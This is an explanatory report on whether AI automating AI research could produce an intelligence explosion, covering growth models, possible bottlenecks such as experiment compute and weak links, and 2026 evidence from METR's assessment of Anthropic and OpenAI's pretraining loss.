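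The value of r can be high even in fields where ideas are clearly getting harder to find. Forethought cites an estimate of about 7 for computer hardware, one of the fields that Bloom and colleagues studied. The industry needed more and more research to keep improving its chips, but each doubling of total research spending still halved the cost of computing about seven times. Forethought thinks this estimate may be somewhat too high. Its best guess for software is between 1 and 4, or between 0.5 and 2 if compute is fixed. Ho and Whitfill make a larger correction for fixed compute, dividing their estimates by three, which puts them all below 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* describes a simulation of the same loop, in which AI labour grows with software while the compute for experiments stays constant. Tadepalli lists the paper's central estimate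 of r as 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

All of these estimates also apply the model well outside the conditions it was built for. Jones designed it for economies where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but an explosion could multiply the number of researchers by thousands within a few years. The model also puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. But Ho and Whitfill point out that researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and that some discoveries have to come before others.

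Even if r is below 1, progress could be very fast for a while. Suppose software is doubling every month when AI takes over the research, and r is 0.7. Each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, but Forethought calculates that software still improves about thirtyfold in the first ten months. If r is 3, the doublings after the first take 19, 12, 7.6 and then 4.8 days. Doubling times can't keep shrinking forever, because r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its physical limits. Nobody knows how far above human-level AI those limits are.

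The estimates make an explosion plausible, and the fact that ideas are getting harder to find is not enough reason to dismiss it. But the estimates don't show that an explosion is likely, because several reasonable corrections are large enough to move r across the threshold.

### The time each round takes

Another problem with the standard model, according to Ord, is that its equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every small advance immediately made all the AI researchers more productive. In practice, improvement comes in rounds. An AI helps find a better method, and developers have to test it and train a new system before that system can do better research. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time.

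This rules out most of the vertical asymptotes. If each round takes at least a minute, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds only a finite amount. To reach infinity by that date, AI would have to go through infinitely many rounds, each taking less time than the last, with the times shrinking towards zero fast enough to have a finite sum.

There is an asymptote only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total, and shrinking towards zero doesn't guarantee that. If the rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit, although slowly. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they add up to two years. Ord proves that A then reaches infinity after two years as long as the gains from the rounds add up to infinity. The gains don't have to increase from round to round, because infinitely many equal gains, however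 small, also add up to infinity.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process of this kind in 1985. Suppose AI researchers run on the computers they are improving, and their first doubling of computer speed takes 2 years. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1 year, the one after that half a year, and so on. These times add up to 4 years, so speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year.

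Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because factories can't produce new chips any faster. The first four doublings take 2 years, 1 year, six months and three months, as before. The fifth takes three months instead of six and a half weeks, and finishes at the end of year 4. Computers are then 32 times as fast as at the start, rather than infinitely fast. After that their speed doubles four times a year, or increases 16-fold each year, so growth is exponential and has no asymptote.

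Growth can be faster than exponential even if each generation of AI takes a minimum time. If AI squared its ability every year, it would go from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in four years. The growth rate would rise every year, but ability would still be finite on every date. In the standard model, any growth faster than exponential leads to an asymptote, where ability becomes infinite on a finite date. Ord argues that once the model includes separate generations, faster-than-exponential growth normally has no asymptote.

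The correction matters most near the end of the curve. In the example with an exponent of 1.5, growth goes from ten times its starting pace to infinity in the last nine or ten weeks, which is less time than many present-day training runs take. Some rounds of improvement are much quicker, since an AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but a new technology for printing chips can take decades to develop. Ord expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements soon if the model itself stays the same.

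He thinks an explosion might go through several phases. Progress would start at the steady exponential rate set by human researchers. As AI took over, each round of improvement would get shorter and the growth rate would climb. Once the rounds could get no shorter, progress would settle at a new, much faster exponential rate, then level off as AI approached a limit on its ability. The fast phase could be dangerous even without a vertical asymptote. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up never increased, people would have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

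Outsiders would struggle to tell whether AI progress was approaching a vertical asymptote. If a good measure of ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the standard model would suggest that it was, but growth can continue in that pattern forever without reaching one. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for post-training on problems with checkable answers.

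### More AI researchers or better ones

In the equation L = C × A, doubling A means the same chips can do twice as much research. The simplest interpretation is that they run twice as many copies of the AI, each no more intelligent than before. Ord therefore says the standard model describes an efficiency explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. Similarly, Ho and Whitfill say that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world.

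Developers can turn some kinds of efficiency into intelligence, for example by spending the savings from cheaper training on a more capable model. But nobody knows how much intelligence a given efficiency gain yields, or whether a researcher who is twice as clever is worth two ordinary researchers or a thousand. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Existing estimates of r mostly measure the cost of training a model, but the number of copies a company can run depends on the cost of running it, and the two costs may not fall at the same rate.

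Ord regards the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. That is true if the AI can already do all the research. Tadepalli models the period before then, defining capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do and efficiency as the amount of work a unit of compute does on those tasks. The tasks depend on one another, so extra work on one can only partly make up for a shortage of work on another.

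If AI could do half of research tasks at almost no cost, people would put all their effort into the other half. Under Tadepalli's main assumption about how far tasks can substitute for each other, total research output could then rise at most about sixfold. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. If every task were strictly necessary, the limits would be only twofold with half of the tasks automated and tenfold with 90%.

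Now suppose AI can do every task, but the available chips provide only as much research labour as the existing human staff. Research output can then at most double. It stays at that level unless AI becomes more efficient, while new ideas keep getting harder to find. Rapid progress in either capability or efficiency can't make up for slow progress in the other.

Tadepalli estimates separate returns for efficiency and capability. For each doubling of total research, the efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles, and the capability return is the number of times the limit set by human work doubles. Progress can keep accelerating only if both returns are above 1.

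Tadepalli pools estimates from the costs of running and training models and finds that efficiency has improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Research staff at the leading companies grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. These rates imply an efficiency return of 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

Tadepalli measures capability by METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI completes successfully half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software rather than extra compute. If the tasks in AI research vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. This gives a capability return of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

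In 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are poor and describe past AI development. The simulations are more useful for showing which inputs matter. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of them. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Measuring how quickly AI is becoming more efficient to run would therefore help more than measuring any other input in the model to determine whether an explosion would occur.

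The capability return is less certain than it looks because it depends on the time horizon. Ord points out that the horizon could rise to infinity if AI became perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer tasks METR tests. The same AI might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new. If research depends on creativity or learning from few examples, the horizon overstates how quickly AI is taking over the work.

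Tadepalli's model could also understate the chance of an explosion. It treats AI that is better than any person at choosing research directions as merely more efficient at that task, so it can't represent an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. It also doesn't allow AI to take over the last human task. But it leaves out the compute researchers need for experiments, and a shortage could hold back even a very large and brilliant workforce.

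## What could slow the acceleration

A company with millions of AI researchers would still have a limited number of chips to test their ideas on. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts this among the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Tasks that AI can't do, training runs that last months, or the need to collect new data might also slow progress.

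### Compute for experiments

AI research uses both labour and compute, so the speed of progress depends heavily on how well one can replace the other. They are substitutes if plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other, as when a careful researcher learns as much from three well-chosen experiments as a careless one does from thirty. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, just as a thousandth driver adds almost nothing to a bus company with ten buses.

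Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. At 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. Suppose labour and compute count equally in research, and labour grows a millionfold while compute stays the same. With economists' usual formula, research output grows about 250,000-fold if σ is 2 and 1,000-fold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, output can't more than double, however much labour grows.

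Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, analyze whether an explosion could happen with fixed compute. The answer depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor. If σ is above 1, whether an explosion happens depends on the returns to research. If σ is below 1, adding AI researchers eventually stops helping, and an explosion could happen only if ideas got easier to find as technology improved. In that case, human researchers could have set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

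The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, uses 27 yearly records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If a company responds by buying far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably substitutes. The baseline version of the model gives a σ of 2.58.

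Their other version counts experiments instead of raw compute. A technique that helps a small model may not help a large one, so researchers may need to run tests close to the size of the company's biggest models. Those models grew so quickly that each test became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even though compute got cheaper. In this version σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help, because they make the compute for tests and for the final training run go further by the same factor. The final model gets better, so a realistic test of it has to grow to match.

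| Data used | σ, baseline | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All four companies | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The data are too poor to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier-sized experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of R&D compute and final training runs took 10%.

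The baseline result is also uncertain, because σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, falls below 1 when compute prices are calculated differently. But a σ of 0.89 would limit progress only weakly. If labour and compute are weighted equally, extra labour could still raise research output about 325-fold before the shortage of compute stopped further gains. A very large and disruptive burst of progress is therefore possible with σ below 1, although endless growth is not.

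Researchers can also get more out of small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full size were reliable, the same chips could run a thousand times as many. Chan and colleagues note that some results already carry over from very small models to large ones, and that further research could improve these predictions. Their example of a small test that misleads is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which brings large gains at high compute but relatively small ones at low compute. A fixed thousandfold reduction in experiment size would also only postpone the limit, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small-scale ones.

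The number of chips need not stay fixed. Forethought puts the chance that the software loop alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%. It gives about 65% for AI that improves chip technology and about 80% for AI that expands chip production. These odds are judgements. The chip loops depend on factories, so an explosion would unfold more slowly the more it relied on them.

### Tasks that resist automation

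If AI can't speed up 10% of the work in a project, the project can go at most ten times faster, as in the strictest case of Tadepalli's model. In a ten-month project, the work AI can't speed up would take one month. If AI does the other nine months' work ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 months, a speed-up of 5.3 times. If AI does that work a hundred times faster, the speed-up is 9.2 times. Even if AI does it instantly, the project still takes one month, a speed-up of ten times.

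A company may not even reach that limit. Suppose ten of its 100 researchers spend all their time choosing which experiments to run, and AI takes over everything else. The company can run ten times as many projects if the other 90 can also choose experiments well, but no more than before if only the original ten have the judgement to do it.

When automation makes some tasks almost free, the tasks that remain scarce determine how much gets done. The economist Charles Jones calls these scarce tasks weak links. Computing has become vastly cheaper since the 1960s, but this has not made the economies of rich countries grow any faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* draws on Jones to argue that compute for running AI researchers becomes less valuable as it outgrows the supply of human labour. People may remain necessary if AI lacks what researchers call taste, the sense of which ideas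 are worth pursuing.

The same paper finds weak links in the software too. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the compute in training, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a hundred times more efficient would not quite double overall efficiency. Some improvements are also limited in size. If code already runs a chip at half its full speed, better code can at most double the speed. AI might therefore cause a burst of progress that stalls once the easy improvements have been made.

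Three AI researchers suggested which research tasks might resist automation longest in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a conversation hosted by Patel (2026), though nobody has measured this. *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese news article by 张, summarises their views. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks that deciding what people want from a model will be the last job left to people. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, distinguishes research with a measurable goal from research where nobody can state the goal in advance. His example of the second kind is Alec Radford's decision, while at OpenAI, to train a model to predict the next word in huge amounts of text when DeepMind was pursuing intelligence through games. O'Neill considers this a human hunch, and worries that present AI may be unable to invent the next approach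 it needs.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) offer the main reply to the weak-links argument in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. The tenfold limit applies only while people still do 10% of the work. If their share halves every six months, the limit rises to 20-fold after six months, 40-fold after a year and 160-fold after two years.

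Their model also includes contributions from outside the field of AI software. Advances in one field of research assist others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In one simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. That simulation starts after AI has taken over the last human tasks in software research, so it doesn't estimate how long automating those tasks will take. Jones could accept the mathematics and still expect gradual change if the last few per cent of the work took decades to automate.

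### Training runs and other delays

If a training run takes three months and everything else is instantaneous, a company can produce four generations of AI a year. Training time limits the number of generations but not the gain from each. Four generations bring a 16-fold gain if each is twice as capable on some measure as the last, and a 10,000-fold gain if each is ten times as capable.

Better algorithms can shorten training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third or less each year. At that rate, a model that takes three months to train now would take one month next year, but it would be no more capable. If a company used the whole gain to train better AI instead, training would still take three months. During an explosion, developers would have to divide the gain between faster training and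 better AI.

AI developers can also improve a model without training a new one from scratch, through more post-training or better tools. O'Neill gives the example of Composer, a model from the coding company Cursor. Every five hours, Cursor tests an updated version and releases it if it does better on the company's own tests.

According to O'Neill, after hundreds of these small updates for a particular customer or task, a model begins to lose general abilities it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning changes the model less and so causes less forgetting, but it adds little new knowledge. Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said in the same conversation that the gains from continuing to train one base model level off, which is why developers eventually start again with a new one. All three researchers nevertheless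 expect the time between releases to shrink from about three months to a week, then a day, then an hour. That would require a solution to forgetting, which nobody has yet demonstrated.

Research involves other waits that a larger workforce can't remove. The economist Philip Trammell examined these limits in a July 2026 paper, which Chan and colleagues cite. Suppose a discovery takes today's researchers five years and includes 20 week-long experiments, each of which depends on the result of the one before. The project will take at least 20 weeks however many AI researchers join it, so it can go at most 13 times faster. AI that thinks faster than people would shorten the time between experiments, which extra copies alone might not do. To go beyond 13 times, it would have to make the experiments shorter or find an approach that needs fewer of them.

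### Data and checkable results

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Experts also struggle to write examples of work beyond their own ability. Developers have therefore relied more on artificial training text and problems with checkable answers.

How quickly a model can learn a skill by trial and error depends on how long each attempt takes to check. Suppose a model needs a million attempts. If a computer can check each one in a second, a thousand computers finish in 17 minutes. If each attempt requires a week in a laboratory, a thousand laboratory benches need 19 years. AI could therefore advance very quickly in programming and mathematics but much more slowly in biology, where simulations can replace only some of the experiments.

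AI research is mostly work that can speed up quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that AI could keep getting better at improving algorithms while its other abilities lag behind, perhaps because those abilities need data that better algorithms can't supply. Such a narrow acceleration would look dramatic in an AI company's efficiency figures but much less so elsewhere.

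Patel disagrees, and expects narrow progress in AI research to produce general progress. He accepts that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and says GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but can't edit his videos. But learning methods often work far beyond the problem they were built for. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming. He argues that if AI researchers found more methods like these, they could make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

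Cindy Wu, a critic of Patel, replied that choosing what to measure is most of the work. A model can raise its score on a bad test without becoming more useful. Patel suggests measures that are harder to exploit, such as how accurately a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether an AI trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Ordinary training is already based on the first. The relativity test would be a far better sign of scientific originality, but researchers would have to assemble the old texts and train a separate model on them for each method they compared.

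Patel also sponsored a study that compared public datasets and model designs released between 2019 and 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better design did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better methods of generating artificial text. AI researchers can do this work without expertise in other fields, so an AI that was good only at AI research could presumably do it too. The study is useful evidence against a data shortage, but it covers only the first stage of training. Schulman says that post-training teams need many people because somebody has to judge how a model should behave in countless situations, and a computer can't check most of those judgements.

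### The general case for doubt

Sceptics can accept that any one limit might be overcome and still doubt that all of them will be. With five independent limits, each with an 80% chance of being overcome, the chance of overcoming all five would be only 33%. But the limits aren't independent, because a great improvement in AI's research judgement would help with choosing experiments, predicting large-scale results from small-scale ones, and finding ways to train models faster. Multiplying the probabilities therefore underestimates the chance of an intelligence explosion.

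Thorstad argues that people who predict an intelligence explosion carry a heavy burden of proof, because they expect growth to accelerate long enough for AI to far surpass human intelligence. Growth could slow because ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up the rest, and physical resources run out. He adds that large improvements in inputs may bring only modest gains in intelligence. In fields such as computer chess and weather forecasting, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at a roughly constant rate.

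The chess example is weaker than it looks, because the size of an improvement depends on the scale used to measure it. Every extra 400 points of chess rating multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so steady growth in rating is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Nobody knows which scale better reflects intelligence. Thorstad's argument works best against the claim that intelligence would rise by orders of magnitude. He treats weaker claims about AI and economic growth separately and says they deserve serious consideration, so his argument doesn't rule out several years of very fast progress.

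Naam, who relies more on recent measurements, calculates that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He also argues that the industry needs exponentially more resources to keep up its present pace, and may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. If he is right, AI could do a growing share of research without any visible acceleration, because its help would only offset the rising difficulty of the work.

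Naam's chart of the loop's strength cites the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, but the paper finds a much smaller shortfall than he does. It measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. For progress to sustain itself, each one-point gain would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The paper's rough estimate for the period since coding agents launched is 9%, so the effect would need to be about 1.7 times as large. It has been growing lately. The two calculations presumably use different inputs. Both also describe a period when people still did much of the research. If weak links limit the pace of research, the loop could strengthen abruptly as the last human tasks are automated. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

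Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who has worked on estimating the returns to research, thinks compute, data and experience of real work have to grow along with better algorithms, so a company can't reach full automation just by doing more research on the chips it already has. He debated Kokotajlo in November 2026 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, an episode introduced by Patel (2026). Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on the Steam store within a year, and robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed, but his median date for full automation is 2040. He still gives an explosion before 2029 a chance of around 20%, which he and Kokotajlo agreed is high enough for society to need a serious plan.

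## Evidence from inside AI companies

If AI is speeding up AI research, the companies building it will find out first. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published some internal measurements, and Anthropic let an outside group study its confidential records. AI clearly does a large part of the work at all three companies, but their figures give very different impressions of how much faster their models are improving as a result.

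### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models. It did not try the unreleased models, so it relied on the company's scores for them.

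The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the earlier pace, the past year's progress would have taken about two years.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that other assumptions about the difficulty of the test tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

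METR also drew on interviews and confidential data. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, and thinks that factors other than AI mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Working on its own, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

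Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This would be important evidence against several of the limits that sceptics expect, but readers can't check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and its stated reason was that the evidence could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress.

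The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement. METR kept control of its conclusions and disclosed weaknesses in the process. Midway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and making models more capable. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also admits that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions.

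The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the confidential version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats an AI-driven doubling of progress as an early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed that threshold.

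### Disputes about the trend

The acceleration is hard to see in Anthropic's public models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that their scores could reflect a one-time jump with the introduction of Mythos, a more capable line of models, rather than a lasting change in pace. Adding recent unreleased models raised an earlier estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change seem more likely.

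The data could also contain both a jump and a smaller acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fits quite well. A single line through such data would be too steep because the jump would be counted as part of the trend. dprkay nevertheless suspects that the pace recently reached about twice the old one, after being closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026.

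A more serious challenge is that Anthropic's speedup in late 2025 may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which OpenAI benefited from a year earlier. nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited AI coding assistants with that change, because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such break in 2024, but showed a similar one in late 2025.

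This would also help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, since OpenAI's faster period is already part of the baseline. It also partly fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. If Anthropic had only caught up on a training method, its scores should keep rising along the new line, whereas if AI is now the main cause, and better AI helps more, the line should get steeper. A year of data is too little to tell which is happening, and outsiders can't see the confidential evidence that persuaded METR.

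### How much faster the researchers would have to be

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much larger. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The calculation has three steps:

1. **From overall progress to algorithms.** Cotra measures progress by the growth of effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so better algorithms must account for all the extra progress. If they supplied half of the earlier progress, they now have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If they supplied two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty, including about AI's share of the acceleration,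 and uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. **From algorithms to labour.** Cotra assumes that researchers and compute for experiments matter about equally, and that the speed of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. If compute for experiments stays on its earlier path, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up. Algorithms that improve 2 to 3 times as fast therefore need 4 to 9 times as much labour.
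3. **From the start of the acceleration to now.** Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra estimates that researchers need to be about 10 times as productive as they would be without AI.

This is a larger effect than giving each researcher nine assistants. Cotra compares it to a researcher thinking, reading and talking ten times as fast, so that they live through ten days for every day that passes outside.

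Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure. But the 12 comes from informal emoji polls on Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. The agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because small changes in the measured pace of progress enormously change the result of Cotra's calculation. The table below applies her first two steps to METR's central estimate and to the two figures that would not have surprised METR, assuming that algorithms supplied half of earlier progress.

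| Overall progress | Improvement in algorithms | Labour needed if experiment compute stays on trend | Labour needed if experiment compute rises as much as labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times as fast | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 2 times as fast | 3 times as fast | 9 times | 3 times |
| 3 times as fast | 5 times as fast | 25 times | 5 times |

With compute on trend, METR's evidence is compatible with researchers being anywhere from under 3 to 25 times as productive, even before the third step. Cotra acknowledges that the true figure could be well above or below 10.

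Some well-informed people had expected much less. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined a claim that AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote it, took this to mean that AI helped the company as much as if every technical employee worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings, and he thought it very unlikely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's report led many people to shorten their timelines.

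### Whether research compute deserves some of the credit

The last column of the table matters because Anthropic may have greatly increased its compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the company had a strong reason to do so. Once AI can write the code for ten ideas in the time people took to write one, the company gains little unless it can also run ten experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute for training models, but the compute for research could still have grown faster.

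Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI makes labour K times as productive and the company also multiplies research compute by K, progress becomes K times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of that speedup and compute 45%. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. Splitting that 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute.

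The result depends on how easily Anthropic could get more compute for research. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, notes that Tadepalli assumes each extra unit costs the same, which is probably false because the company must either buy chips or take them from training and customers. If the cost rises steeply, Anthropic would have added less compute and AI would account for more of the acceleration. By Tadepalli's calculation, AI's share reaches 80% only if each doubling of research compute makes the next unit about 2.5 times as expensive.

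Spending figures don't show whether growth in compute explains an acceleration in AI progress. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That total includes training and serving customers as well as research. Even rapid growth in research compute would explain an acceleration only if it were faster than earlier growth.

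Tadepalli and METR may also mean different things by AI's share. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI gave it more ideas to test, then taking away the AI would also remove the reason for much of the extra compute. In that sense, AI would have caused more than 44% of the acceleration. Tadepalli's division is more useful for predicting what would happen if AI kept improving while research compute stopped growing. Researchers would have more ideas than they could test, and progress would slow.

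If Tadepalli is right, Cotra's figure for labour is too high. Algorithms could improve three times as fast with three times the labour and three times the research compute, instead of nine times the labour. Researchers would still be far more productive than before, but the gain would be much smaller than the staff polls suggest.

### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of the company's AI R&D that AI leads, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company uses its compute. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the ratings behind this estimate came from Anthropic's own models.

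The increase is striking, but the share of work that Claude leads can't be converted directly into a research speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Counting Claude's help with work that researchers lead themselves would raise this figure, and counting the time they spend supervising Claude would lower it. The models that rated the work might also have misidentified who led it, or given easy tasks the same weight as hard ones.

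On 22 November, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training begins. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines, meeting in February 2026, to the results for 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5 in 2022. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

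Loss is measured here as the logarithm of perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before February and 14% a year afterwards. Each tenfold increase in compute normally reduces loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in compute should have made the line flatter. The fact that it got steeper therefore needs an explanation.

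AI's help with research is one possible explanation for the steep fall in loss. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers another that requires no contribution from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so it had a backlog of untested human ideas and computing power that it hadn't yet put into larger models. Around March 2026, close to the bend in the line, it trained a model known as Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The steep fall in loss since then could come from OpenAI working through this backlog, in which case the fall should slow once the backlog is used up.

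The bend coincides with a known change at OpenAI, so it is weak evidence that AI caused the acceleration. It is better evidence against the view that pretraining had little room left for improvement.

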